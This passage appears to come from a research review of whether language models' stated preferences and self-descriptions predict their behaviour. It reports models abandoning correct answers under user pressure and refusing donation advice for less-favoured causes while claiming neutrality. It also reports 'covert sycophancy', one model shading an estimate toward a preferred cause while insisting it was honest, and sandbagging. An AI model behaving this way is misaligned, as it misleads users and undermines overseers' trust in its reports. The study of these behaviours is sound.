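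When the right answer is known, evaluators can check whether each change made the answer right or wrong. *Certainty robustness* (Saadat and Nemzer, 2026) reports a test of four models on 200 maths and reasoning questions. The researchers replied "Are you sure?" in one version of each conversation and "You are wrong!" in another, and counted right and wrong answers before and after the reply. The table shows their counts as shares.

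| Model | Right answers lost, "Are you sure?" | Wrong answers fixed, "Are you sure?" | Right answers lost, "You are wrong!" | Wrong answers fixed, "You are wrong!" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 23% | 8% | 35% |
| GPT-5.2 | 54% | 9% | 23% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7% | 14% | 71% | 16% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 8% | 9% | 19% | 14% |

Gemini's changes were mostly selective, since it changed a much larger share of its wrong answers to right ones than of its right answers to wrong ones. GPT-5.2 abandoned more than half of its right answers when the user asked whether it was sure. Claude kept its right answers when asked the same question but abandoned 71% of them when the user flatly contradicted it.

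There was no matched control, so some of these changes might have happened without a challenge. But chance can't explain the large differences between the two replies, because both followed the same first answers. GPT-5.2 and Claude ranked in opposite orders here under two disputes that offered no alternative answer, although Huang and Zhang had found that such disputes mostly ranked models alike. Of the disputes they tested, "Are you sure?" also gave the least consistent results when reworded.

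Huang and Zhang tested six models on arithmetic problems with known answers and included a control. In each problem, a short program updates two numbers over many rounds, and the model has to determine whether one of them ends above or below a threshold. When the user disputed Claude Sonnet 4.6's answer, the effect on its flip rate was 65 points greater if the answer was wrong than if it was right. For an opposing opinion, the difference was 51 points.

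Sonnet 4.6's replies suggest that, for this model, a challenge worked largely as a request to check the answer. The model wrote out calculations in 15% of control replies, but in 70% to 91% of replies under four of the six polite challenges. Between 85% and 94% of the replies with calculations ended on the correct side.

Haiku 4.5 mostly gave way without checking. After the user stated an opposing opinion, it changed its answer in 98% of the replies that contained no written calculation, and it abandoned right answers more readily than wrong ones. In one reply, it said it would recalculate, showed no calculation, and gave a new wrong value that supported the user. After "Are you sure?", however, it gave up wrong answers more readily than right ones, so whether pressure improved its answers depended on what the user said.

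Written work can also make a model less likely to correct a mistake. When Huang and Zhang disputed wrong answers from Sonnet 4.6, it corrected them 29 to 41 percentage points less often if it had been given a full derivation with one planted error than if it had been given only the wrong result. After "I don't think your answer is right", it still corrected 57% of the flawed derivations and abandoned only 6% of the sound ones.

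A model can be deferring to the user even when it changes a wrong answer to a right one. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) separated the effect of disputing an answer from that of supplying a replacement. On short factual questions, small open models rarely fixed an error when the user only asked again. Of 81 errors that Qwen 2.5 7B had already repeated once, further requests fixed two and a new conversation fixed none. Supplying the correct answer fixed 75% to 95% of errors. But supplying a plausible false answer also turned many right answers wrong, so the models mostly adopted whatever answer the user gave.

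Tran's results differ from Sonnet 4.6's results on arithmetic, probably because a model can redo a calculation but can't work out a fact it never learned. A challenge is therefore a fairer test of reconsideration when the model can check its answer and the user doesn't suggest a different one.

Models also give up correct answers in response to arguments when no user has disagreed, so "deference to the user" is too narrow a description of these errors. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) showed seven models an argument for a wrong option after the models had answered a multiple-choice question correctly, and told them only that the reasoning supported another choice. Flip rates ranged from 17.5% for Qwen 3.5 35B to 97.3% for Llama 3.1 8B, with GPT-5.1 at 23.4%. Telling a model that it had written the argument itself in an earlier session raised the rate for all seven,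 by an average of 7 percentage points.

A changed answer may also not last. Dutta and colleagues examined 46 conversations in which Llama 3.2 3B had accepted a false correction. They asked the original question again and told the model to disregard earlier claims. It answered correctly 16 times when the whole conversation was still present, and 42 times when only the question and a neutral acknowledgment remained. The false answer therefore depended largely on the earlier conversation. Starting a new conversation isn't a general remedy, though, because it also removes true corrections. In another test, models kept 163 of 200 true corrections, but none when a procedure rechecked their answers in new conversations.

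### What happens over a long conversation

Chatbot conversations often last much longer than a single challenge, and agents may read long documents before they answer. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models the same questions before and after a longer task. In some tasks, another model debated them or tried to persuade them over ten rounds. In others, they read or researched political material that wasn't presented as persuasion.

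After debating moral dilemmas and safety questions with another model, GPT-5 changed its stated position 55% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 changed it 25% of the time. When the other model used factual information to persuade them, the figures were 73% and 27%. Most of the change in stated positions came in the first few rounds, while the actions the models chose kept shifting as the conversation went on.

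On political questions, Grok 4 changed its answer 27% of the time after reading long texts and 11% after doing its own research. For GPT-5, the figures were 13.5% and 1.7%. After reading, the models' answers generally shifted in the political direction of the text. Hiding the sentences most closely related to a question had no consistent effect, so the models were probably responding to more than specific arguments about that question.

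Geng and colleagues did not compare these tasks with a neutral conversation of the same length, so the percentages include any changes that would have happened anyway. The research task provides a rough check for GPT-5's political answers. Only 1.7% changed after research, so chance is unlikely to explain the 13.5% that changed after reading. This check is less useful for Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose rates were 13% after reading and 9.5% after research. It does not apply to the debates, which used different questions. Some of those were safety requests that one model had accepted and another had refused, and a model's answers to such borderline requests may be unstable.

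In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had pairs of models discuss 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. After each turn, each model filled in a short questionnaire measuring its stance, with the conversation so far in view. In the main experiment, they instructed one model to support a proposal and the other to oppose it. In a comparison condition, two copies of the same model talked without assigned sides.

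Without sides, models settled at different levels of support. Grok 4.1 remained fairly supportive and Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed slightly below the midpoint, and neither became steadily more extreme. With sides, Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to drift toward neutral from both directions, and some GPT models that started out opposed became more supportive. Grok stayed strongly supportive throughout.

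A questionnaire completed after 20 turns can therefore give a different result from one completed at the start, and the difference depends on the model and its assigned role. A model may drift toward neutral because the other model persuaded it, or because the instruction to take a side had less influence as the conversation grew. The condition without sides can't separate these explanations, because it removes both the assigned role and the disagreement.

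A long conversation can also make a model's answers firmer without changing their direction. In *PoliticsBench*, Khetan and Khetan (2026) tested eight models in 20 political role-plays, on subjects such as unionising a workplace. Each had four stages: a conflict, a choice between competing loyalties, a deadline, and a look back at what was lost through the decision. Three models scored the replies for political values and for commitment, from 0 for no stance to 5 for a strong stance backed by action. One of the three, Claude, was also among the models tested.

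Average commitment was 3.08 when the models answered direct political questions and 4.47 during the role-plays. Their average position on a 200-point left–right scale moved by 0.6 points between the first stage and the last. Grok moved the most, 8.4 points to the right. These are averages over 20 scenarios, so movements in opposite directions could have cancelled out.

The rise in commitment doesn't show that the models had been hiding firm views. In the third stage, where commitment peaked at 4.75, models had to name their "non-negotiables", and a reply that follows that instruction will sound committed. Paraphrasing the scenario also changed the scores more in the later stages, so the firmest answers depended more on its exact wording than the earlier ones did.

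## Do preferences measured by choices predict what a model does?

A model can rank outcomes consistently without the ranking affecting what it does. Researchers have therefore tested whether measured preferences predict the advice a model gives, the requests it refuses, the tasks it picks and the quality of its work. The results vary widely between these behaviors.

### What counts as a revealed preference?

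Economists distinguish the preferences people state from those their choices reveal, because the two often differ. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, applied this distinction to language models. They asked models 23 general questions, such as whether it is morally acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and treated the answers as stated preferences. They treated the models' choices in short scenarios as revealed preferences. In one scenario, the model controls a car that will hit five pedestrians unless it swerves into someone else. On average, the share of answers that followed a given principle differed between the general questions and the scenarios by 37 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

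Some of these gaps may arise because the questions don't match. One general question is whether people put looks before money when choosing a partner. In the paired scenario, the model plays Peter, who has to say which of two women he likes. A model can answer that most people put looks first and have Peter choose the higher earner without contradicting itself.

*AI Revealed Preferences* rejects this use of the term, because a model answering a question about a car has no reason to think it is driving one. The paper reserves "revealed preference" for choices that the model must carry out. Using separate names for the two kinds of choice avoids the confusion. In a *contextual choice*, the model picks an option inside a described scenario but doesn't have to act on it. In a *consequential choice*, the model then has to act on what it picked, for example by doing the task.

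In *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026), models picked one of two tasks expecting to do it, but the researchers stopped the output before the work began. This is close to a consequential choice because the model chose under the same conditions as if it had gone on to do the work.

### Medical decisions and the costs they imply

In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' contextual choices were consistent with one another. Given a patient's details, a model could diagnose an illness, rule it out or defer the decision. In a separate conversation, it estimated the probability, p, that the patient was ill. No patient's treatment depended on the choices, although the paper calls them "consequential".

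If a false alarm costs c_FP, a missed illness c_FN and a deferral c_defer, the expected cost of each decision is

diagnose: (1 − p) × c_FP

rule out: p × c_FN

defer: c_defer

A model that treats a missed illness as four times as bad as a false alarm should diagnose rather than rule out the illness whenever the probability of illness is above 20%. The decision alone doesn't reveal the costs. A model might diagnose because it assigns the illness a high probability, or because it gives great weight to avoiding a miss. The probability estimates help to separate these explanations. Yamin and colleagues found the costs that best explained each model's decisions, then counted how many decisions matched them. They also asked the models what costs they would use.

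| Model | Decisions matching the fitted costs | Decisions matching the costs the model reported | Decisions matching refitted costs, with the model's own probability in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 82% | 24% | 87% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 75% | 58% | 100% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 73% | 41% | 95% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | 55% | 85% |

The comparison favors the fitted costs because the researchers chose them to match these same decisions. Some models also deferred almost every time in some settings, which is an easy pattern to match. Even so, the models' own reports were poor descriptions of their decisions.

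Putting the probability in the prompt made models' decisions more regular, but it also made them act as if deferring carried a larger penalty. A model can therefore be coherent under one protocol and appear to have different preferences under another.

Yamin and colleagues also told the models which costs to apply and predicted how much their decisions would improve. The predictions had a correlation of 0.56 with the actual improvement. The fitted costs therefore give some information about decisions that weren't used to fit them, though those decisions still involved the same kind of medical case.

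### Advice and refusals

*When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models' stated preferences affect their behavior in separate conversations. Five unnamed frontier models said which they preferred in every pair of 72 entities that could receive a donation. The models also ranked 36 of the entities in a single reply, and these rankings had correlations of 0.91 to 0.92 with the rankings from the pairwise answers.

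A simulated user then asked which of two entities to donate to. The ranking implied by this advice correlated with the preference ranking at 0.94 to 0.98. When the user wanted to divide $100,000 among the 36 entities, the correlations were 0.80 to 0.91.

The highest correlations partly reflect how similar the two questions are, since both name two entities and ask the model to choose one. The advice prompt also acknowledged that the decision was subjective, which may have encouraged models to use their own preferences. But the correlations stayed high when models divided up a sum of money, which is a less similar task. No money changed hands, so these were contextual choices. For a user who wants advice, though, the recommendation is the behavior that matters. Recommending what it prefers isn't necessarily a fault in a model, because it might prefer a charity that does more good and be right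 to recommend it.

Models often refused to give these answers unless Slama and colleagues started the reply for them or told them to begin by agreeing to help. The researchers repeated each refused question up to 100 times and counted the attempts. All five models refused more often when the question involved less-preferred entities, with rank correlations of 0.57 to 0.83.

The reasons models gave for refusing also varied with their preferences. For three models, 96–99% of refusals about the most-preferred quarter of entities described donating as a personal decision, compared with 51–61% for the least-preferred quarter, where 27–30% appealed to neutrality instead. A user who reads that the model must stay neutral cannot tell that it is readier to recommend other causes.

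Preferences can also influence answers that should not depend on them. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) had models settle an argument among friends by picking one of two outings at random. The higher a model rated its liking for an activity in a separate conversation, the more often it tended to pick that activity. The correlation was 0.82 for GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting, 0.61 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.46 for Claude Opus 4.8. It disappeared when the models could use a coin-flipping tool.

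A model might favor an activity because it thinks users would benefit from it. To check this, Betley and colleagues also collected ratings of user welfare. These ratings explained Opus 4.8's choices better than its own liking for the activities did, while the reverse was true for Gemini.

### Picking a task and then doing it

*AI Revealed Preferences* is the main study of consequential choices. It gave twenty models from ten companies a choice between two tasks. Each model wrote its choice on the first line and then started work. In one experiment, both options were the same kind of task, but one was twice as long. Models picked the shorter version more often when the task was tedious, such as converting temperatures, than when it was creative, such as writing metaphors. This difference held when the tedious and creative tasks had the same output length, and it was larger in more capable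 models.

In another experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer. They tended to prefer explaining concepts and to avoid product recommendations and ethical judgments. They also avoided questions whose honest answer the asker would not want to hear. This feature lowered a question's rating by an estimated 310 Elo points, which means that a model would pick such a question over an otherwise identical one only about 14% of the time.

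The researchers call this "covert sycophancy". The name fits if the models avoid these questions because the truth is unwelcome, but each model labeled the questions itself, and the models agreed only moderately on the labels. The practical effect also depends on whether a model can choose between tasks. A chatbot asked an awkward question has no easier one to answer instead, but an agent working through a queue of customer complaints could leave the awkward ones until last.

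Nearly every model's favorite questions were 20 that the researchers had written with a model's help. They were meant to prompt the kind of reflective essay models produce when told to write anything they like, and the researchers call this a preference for "leisure". But the other 180 questions came from people on the website Quora, and the models also preferred well-written questions, so the 20 may have appealed to them partly because they were better written.

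A third experiment used professional tasks from nine sectors of the economy. Models tended to choose technical and scientific work over real estate. The software cut them off after 300 tokens, so they didn't finish the work, but they had no warning of this when they chose.

Six or seven of the twenty models, depending on the experiment, strongly favored the first or second option regardless of content. More capable models had more consistent preferences overall. Without the strongly biased models, this trend weakened somewhat for the Quora questions and was no longer detectable for the professional tasks.

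The model also had to choose one task from each of these pairs, so "avoids" means only "picks less often than the alternative". *Social Priors* (2026) uses the same method but lets the model decline both tasks. This distinguishes tasks the model would rather not do from tasks it merely likes less. The paper also varies who benefits from the work, and in one version nobody will read the result.

*AI Revealed Preferences* shows that consequential choices follow a pattern but doesn't test whether stated preferences predict those choices. *Motivation in Large Language Models* reports that models' ratings of their own motivation matched the tasks they picked. In *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a post about research on effort, Christopher Ackerman suggests that when a model rates how much it would like a task, it may be predicting how well it would do it. If so, the ratings and choices could agree because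 both follow the model's estimate of its own ability.

### From simple choices to strategic games

Preferences measured in one set of choices can also fail to predict choices in another. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) gave three open models 15 tests in which the models divided money or paid for environmental benefits. The same models then played three games with a partner that followed a fixed rule.

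In the public goods game, each player gets ten tokens per round and decides how many to contribute. If each contributed token returns 0.5 tokens to the contributor and gives 0.8 to the partner, a player who contributes all ten loses five tokens and the partner gains eight. A selfish player therefore contributes nothing, and a player who cares equally about both contributes all ten.

Abels and colleagues described preferences in the tests and the games with the same formula. Apart from a constant scaling factor, the value of an outcome is

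θ_m[(1 − θ_a)X + θ_a·Y] − θ_eq|X − Y| + θ_env·E

where X is the model's own payoff, Y is the partner's and E is the effect on the environment. The weights θ_m, θ_eq and θ_env show how much money, equality and the environment matter. If θ_a is 0.5, the model counts its partner's money as much as its own, and if θ_a is 0, it ignores its partner's money. They estimated these weights together with the model's tendency to make errors, and for the games also its tendency to plan only one step ahead, so that a mistake would not automatically count as selfishness.

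In the tests, θ_a was close to 0.5 for all three models. In the games it was close to zero, and the models usually gave the environment much less weight than they had in the tests. Poor planning can't fully explain this gap, because it also appeared in the final round, when there were no later moves to plan for. In every combination of model and game, the model earned more for itself than the tests had predicted.

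All of these choices were contextual, since the tokens had no value outside the game. The models may have been selfish in the games, or they may have taken the word "game" as an instruction to score well. The prompt also included the rule the partner would follow, so the models may have been less generous because they knew the partner was a script. Abels and colleagues used only one description of each game, so they couldn't test how much the wording mattered.

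Behavior in one game was a better guide to behavior in another. In a second experiment, the researchers told the models what to care about, such as only the environment or only their own earnings. Preference weights and error rates estimated from one game usually predicted choices in another at least as accurately as the assumption that the models followed their instructions perfectly. An evaluator who wants to predict how an agent will share resources would therefore do better to watch it in a similar situation than to give it a standard test of generosity.

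### Do models work harder for outcomes they prefer?

Slama and colleagues also tested whether preferences affect performance. They gave the five models a passage and a yes/no question about it, and told them that a correct answer would let the user donate prize money to one of the 72 entities. Two models were more accurate when the money would go to entities they preferred, with rank correlations of 0.55 and 0.64. One showed signs of the opposite pattern, and two showed no clear relationship.

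A rank correlation doesn't show how large an effect is, and even the strongest effect was tiny. The model with the correlation of 0.64 answered 88.9% of questions correctly for its least-preferred entities and 89.5% for its most-preferred ones.

Refusals on this test also differed between models. One model refused more often when a less-preferred entity would benefit, another when a more-preferred one would, and two never refused.

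On longer tasks that required web searches or computer security skills, Slama and colleagues found no significant effect of preference, but the test could have detected only large effects. For the security tasks, each model had 400 attempts for its five favorite entities and 400 for its five least favorite. If a model succeeds half the time and the attempts are independent, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 7 percentage points, more than ten times the effect on the reading questions. Slama and colleagues also say they did not directly measure sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability.

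Zhou and Ackerman (2026) designed a more sensitive test in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They had seven models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving different animals or enacting different policies, and fitted a ranking of the outcomes to each model's choices. The rankings predicted 94.4% of the choices not used to fit them.

The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund an outcome, such as saving 60 giant pandas, if the model's entry won. Each prompt had two versions, one with an outcome from the top third of that model's ranking and one with an outcome from the bottom third. Three AI judges compared the two entries without seeing what the sponsor had promised.

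Across 8,400 comparisons, offering a preferred outcome made no detectable difference. The researchers also used three other pairs of prompts:

| First prompt compared with second | Win rate for the first | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome, less-preferred outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Plea for maximum effort, no plea | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "You are a world-class" writer, "You are a skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
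| Harmful outcome, no outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The plea for effort improved the same kinds of writing, as judged by the same process, so a result near 50% can't mean that the writing had no room to improve or that the judges couldn't recognize better work. The plea also made the essays about 17 words longer on average, while a preferred outcome made them 0.3 words longer.

Zhou and Ackerman also compared prompts offering a preferred outcome with the ordinary prompts that the plea had beaten. The plea's win shows that the models had not already been doing their best on the ordinary prompts, but the prompts offering a preferred outcome won only 48.6% of the time. Larger differences in preference did not help, and neither did letting the models reason before writing an essay.

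The experiment can't rule out a very small effect. The interval extends to an average advantage of 3.6 points over an even split, compared with the 26.8 points that the plea produced.

These results also affect how to read the test by Slama and colleagues. Before settling on writing tasks, Ackerman tried strongly urging models to make an effort on standard tests of science, mathematics and coding, and their scores did not improve. If models already do as well as they can on questions with a correct answer, their accuracy is a poor measure of whether they care who benefits.

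### Could a preference be real without working as an incentive?

Measured preferences predict a model's behavior best when the behavior is itself a choice between similar options, as with donation advice, and worst when the task is fixed and only the quality of the work can vary. This could mean that models have no preferences beyond a habit of answering comparison questions in a certain way, or that offering a model a reward is a poor way to measure its preferences.

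People work harder for a cause because they want it to succeed and believe their effort will help. A model could prefer that pandas survive without believing that its effort will help them. For example, it might not believe that a sponsor exists. Its training also rewards good work regardless of who benefits, and Slama and colleagues suggest that this could outweigh its preferences. In the competition, the essay prompt told models to "focus solely on the essay topic", which they could have taken as an instruction to ignore the prize.

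Ackerman replies that harmful outcomes, presented in the same way, did lower the quality of the work, and that models that reasoned before writing seldom expressed suspicion about the offer. This is good evidence that the models understood what the sponsor had promised, but weaker evidence that an outcome can motivate them, because training models not to help with bioweapons could make their work worse even if they don't weigh the consequences.

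*Do LLMs Have Desires?* reports one exception to the null result. When the gap between the two outcomes was largest, the entry written for the preferred outcome won more often. This effect came entirely from government policies, and the models seemed to write worse for policies they disliked rather than better for policies they liked.

Betley and colleagues found stronger evidence that outcomes can matter. They asked models to estimate the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user had a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause if it fell on the other. Most models' estimates shifted toward the side that helped the good cause. In one run, the good cause would get the money if the estimate was below 40 million. Claude Opus 4.6 started at 54 million and kept revising until it reached 36 million, while insisting that it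 was being honest.

In a smaller experiment, Betley and colleagues told models to send bitcoin to recipients with a tool that always failed, and counted how many times they tried. The number of attempts correlated with how much the model said it liked a donation to that recipient, at 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. With only about 15 recipients, a correlation of 0.50 has a 95% interval from roughly 0 to 0.8. The count also leaves out refusals, which did not depend only on how much the model said it liked the donation. GPT-5.5 refused nearly every request to fund an American political party or campaign on either side, which looks more like a rule than a preference.

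These results show that an outcome attached to a task can affect what a model does. They also suggest why the writing competition found no effect. A model can secure the good donation by picking a different number, or help a recipient by pressing the same button again. To win a competition, it has to write better throughout, and it can't be sure that this will be enough. The models also differed, since Zhou and Ackerman did not test the most capable ones because of the cost, while Betley and colleagues tested frontier models.

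A fairer test would compare choices and writing using the same models and outcomes. A model would first choose which project the sponsor should fund, with the choice taking effect, and then write entries for the project it chose and the one it rejected. If it reliably chose the pandas but wrote no better for them, its preference would guide its choices without motivating it to write better. People should enter the same competition, because Zhou and Ackerman didn't compare the models with people, and it isn't known how much better people write when the prize goes to a cause they favor.

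## Do questionnaires and self-descriptions predict what a model does?

Testing how a model chooses, works and gives advice can take thousands of conversations. A questionnaire takes much less effort, and psychologists have used questionnaires for decades to measure people's values and personality. If models' descriptions of themselves predicted their behavior, evaluators could skip much of this testing.

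Researchers most often give models the Big Five Inventory, a questionnaire with 44 statements. The evaluator puts a statement such as "I see myself as someone who has a forgiving nature" in a prompt and asks the model to rate its agreement from 1 to 5. Some statements describe the opposite of a trait, so the evaluator reverses their scores. The evaluator then averages the ratings for each of five broad traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism.

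Psychologists check such scores for *reliability* and *predictive validity*. Reliability is how consistent the answers are, for example whether statements about the same trait get similar ratings. Predictive validity is how well the score predicts behavior, usually measured as a correlation. Someone who always claims to be punctual but always arrives late gives reliable answers that don't predict their behavior.

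Questionnaires are often poor predictors of people's behavior too. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that broad traits rarely correlate with a specific behavior at more than about 0.20, while what people say they intend to do in a specific situation correlates with their behavior at about 0.47. Squaring these correlations shows that broad traits rarely account for more than about 4% of the variation in behavior, while specific intentions account for about 22%.

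Several of the same researchers had already tested whether broad traits predict models' behavior. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave twelve assistant models the Big Five Inventory and a self-control questionnaire, then tested their risk-taking, stereotyping, honesty and sycophancy. Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a behavior were statistically significant. Of those, 52% went in the same direction as in people, and chance would give 50%. One model, Qwen3 235B, did better than chance, but a single exception among twelve models isn't surprising.

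Han and colleagues also compared six of the models with versions from before assistant training, and found that training had made most trait scores more stable. A stable self-description is therefore weak evidence that a model will act on it. But the test may have been too hard, because broad traits predict behavior poorly even in people, and the models answered the questionnaires and did the tasks in separate conversations.

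### The same conversation or a separate one

Kocielnik and colleagues varied both the questionnaire and the conversation. They gave eleven models four tasks:

- **Risk-taking:** the model decides how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that good cards earn points and bad ones lose them.
- **Sycophancy:** the model answers a moral dilemma, sees an opposing opinion and answers again.
- **Honesty:** the model answers factual questions, rates its confidence and later rates it again.
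- **Implicit bias:** the model matches words linked to social groups with other words, which shows whether it follows stereotypes.

Besides the Big Five Inventory, the researchers used a questionnaire based on the theory of planned behavior, which the psychologist Icek Ajzen developed to predict specific actions. It covers a respondent's attitude to one behavior, the social pressure to do it, their control over it and their intention to do it. For the card task, one statement might be "I intend to flip cards carefully". Each questionnaire had two versions describing different approaches to the task, such as judging independently or deferring when uncertain.

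The researchers ran both versions under 27 combinations of temperature, random seed and system prompt, which gave about 54 results per model and task. They scored how well the model's behavior fit the approach in the questionnaire, calculated the correlation between self-report and behavior within each model, and averaged the correlations across models.

| Task | Self-report used | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
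|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-taking | Intention | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Sycophancy | Intention | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Honesty | Attitude | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Implicit bias | Intention | −0.59 | −0.66 |

Broad traits did not predict behavior under either arrangement. On the first three tasks, the best of them had a correlation of only 0.06 to 0.07 with behavior in the same conversation.

The specific questionnaire had an average correlation of 0.40 on those three tasks in the same conversation, which Kocielnik and colleagues describe as human-level. But the human figure comes from comparing different people, while the model figure comes from comparing a model with itself under different settings and questionnaires. The similar numbers don't show that self-reports are equally useful for models and people.

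The models also differed widely from one another, which the averages don't show. When the researchers used separate conversations and pooled the tasks, only Claude Haiku 4.5 (0.65) and Llama 3.3 70B (0.66) kept a clearly positive correlation. Qwen3 235B's correlation fell from 0.72 to −0.14. The result for honesty came mainly from three models with correlations of 0.86 to 0.97, while seven others had correlations of 0.15 or below.

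The negative correlation for implicit bias can appear even when a model's behavior never changes. Suppose a model always makes stereotyped associations, but agrees with the questionnaire that describes unbiased sorting and disagrees with the one that describes fast, intuitive sorting. Its behavior then fits the approach it rejected, which produces a negative correlation. The researchers compare the correlation to a pattern in people, where trying to suppress a bias can go along with showing more of it. But when Kocielnik and colleagues compared matched pairs of runs using the raw bias scores, only a weak relationship remained (0.16). The safer conclusion is that models say they will sort without bias and then follow stereotypes anyway.

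### A questionnaire can change the behavior that follows

Kocielnik and colleagues compared each model's results between the two arrangements to find out why the correlation for sycophancy disappeared. Self-reports of sycophancy stayed fairly similar (a correlation of 0.59), but sycophantic behavior did not (−0.02). For implicit bias, behavior was almost identical in both arrangements (0.98).

The questionnaire changed how the models responded to disagreement. After answering questions about independent judgment, they kept their answers when challenged in 99.7% of runs. In a new conversation, several of the same models gave in 75% to 100% of the time. Qwen3 235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 reversed their behavior almost completely.

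The researchers infer that a self-report still in the context works like a weak instruction. The context already contains statements about thinking independently and ratings endorsing them, and the model's next replies fit that text. The experiment doesn't show whether the statements alone would have had this effect or whether the model's own ratings mattered too. An evaluator could test this by showing the statements without asking for ratings, or by writing the ratings into the conversation.

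If an evaluator asks a model whether it would stand by its judgment and then disputes one of its answers in the same conversation, the evaluator could therefore conclude that the model is hardly sycophantic. A user who never asked the first question might see the model give in nearly every time. The questionnaire and the challenge therefore need separate conversations. Running the challenge both with and without the questionnaire before it would also show how much the questionnaire changes the model's response, just as a matched control shows the effect of a challenge. The same-conversation result is still useful for a product whose system prompt contains similar statements about the model standing by its judgment.

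A shared conversation also complicates a study of privacy. In *Value–Action Alignment in Large Language Models under Privacy–Prosocial Conflict*, Chen, Yu and Hu (2026) gave ten models questionnaires about their concern for privacy, their willingness to help others and their acceptance of sharing personal data for public health. People who are more concerned about privacy tend to share less, and people who are more willing to help others tend to share more. The researchers ran the questionnaires 100 times per model and tested whether each model's answers followed both patterns.

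They estimated six links between values and data sharing. For each, they divided the estimate by its standard error to get z, and calculated

loss = −ln Φ(a × z)

where a is 1 if the link is positive in people and −1 if it is negative, and Φ(x) is again the share of a standard bell curve below x. A loss near 0 is strong evidence that the model follows the human pattern. If the values and the sharing answers were unrelated, the loss would average about 1.

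GPT-4o had an average loss of 0.11, and GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 70B both had losses of about 0.23, so these models' values predicted their answers about sharing the way people's values do. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini both had losses of about 0.86, which is close to what chance would produce, though Chen and colleagues call it weak alignment. Mistral 7B (2.27) and Qwen3 14B (4.91) did not follow the human pattern, and the calculation failed for GPT-4 and DeepSeek R1.

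No model shared any data, since the "action" was itself a questionnaire. It came last, in a prompt that summarized the model's earlier scores. When the sharing questions came first, GPT-4o's loss rose to 1.09 or 1.55, depending on the order of the other two questionnaires. The human-like pattern may therefore have depended on the prompt including the model's stated values.

### A questionnaire written for language models

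Questions about human personality may also miss the ways models differ. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) tests this with 300 questions about things models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unrequested disclaimers. Twenty-five models from 17 developers answered each question 30 times, each time in a new conversation.

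Contreras then used factor analysis, which finds groups of questions whose answers rise and fall together. This produced five factors based on 100 of the questions, and the scores were highly reliable. To measure behavior, Contreras had each model reply five times to each of 20 ordinary user requests. Three AI judges rated all 2,500 replies, and 151 people rated 300 of them.

| Factor | Typical of a high score | Self-report vs human ratings | AI judges vs human ratings |
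|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | Adapts to the user, organizes the reply | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| Deference | Stays within the request, withholds judgment | −0.10 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | Refuses ambiguous requests | −0.14 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | Gives original, confident opinions | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | Adds preambles, disclaimers and offers | 0.40 | 0.53 |

These correlations compare models with one another, which is what someone choosing between products needs. Self-reports had an average correlation of only 0.09 with the human ratings (interval −0.07 to 0.18). Verbosity was the only factor on which self-reports came close to matching behavior, but its interval ran from −0.18 to 0.70. Models that described themselves as more verbose didn't reliably write more words (a correlation of 0.12).

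Noisy human ratings could hide a real relationship with the models' self-reports. If the ratings have reliability R, from 0 to 1, even a perfect self-report would correlate with them at only about √R. For verbosity, R was 0.31, so the highest expected correlation was about 0.56, and the self-reports reached 71% of that. For guardedness, R was 0.62 and the limit was almost 0.8, yet the correlation was slightly negative, which noise in the ratings can't explain. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as much less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

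The study is evidence against explaining the gap by the use of questions borrowed from human psychology, but the survey format could still be responsible. Contreras measured the same tendencies with both statements and short scenarios, and the models' rankings on the two formats were unrelated (an average correlation of −0.07). There may also be a moderate relationship for one or two factors. Contreras estimates that a study would need about 50 models to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.40.

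The self-reports about responsiveness also agreed better with the AI judges' ratings (0.53) than with the human ratings (0.18). The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04), and Contreras did not correct for running several tests. If the difference is real, an evaluator who checked this part of the questionnaire only against AI judges would wrongly think it predicted what people see.

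### When the purpose of a question is obvious

Models may give consistent answers to questionnaires because the wording makes clear what each statement measures. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, giving eight open models long and short questionnaires about the Big Five traits and ten basic values, such as benevolence and power.

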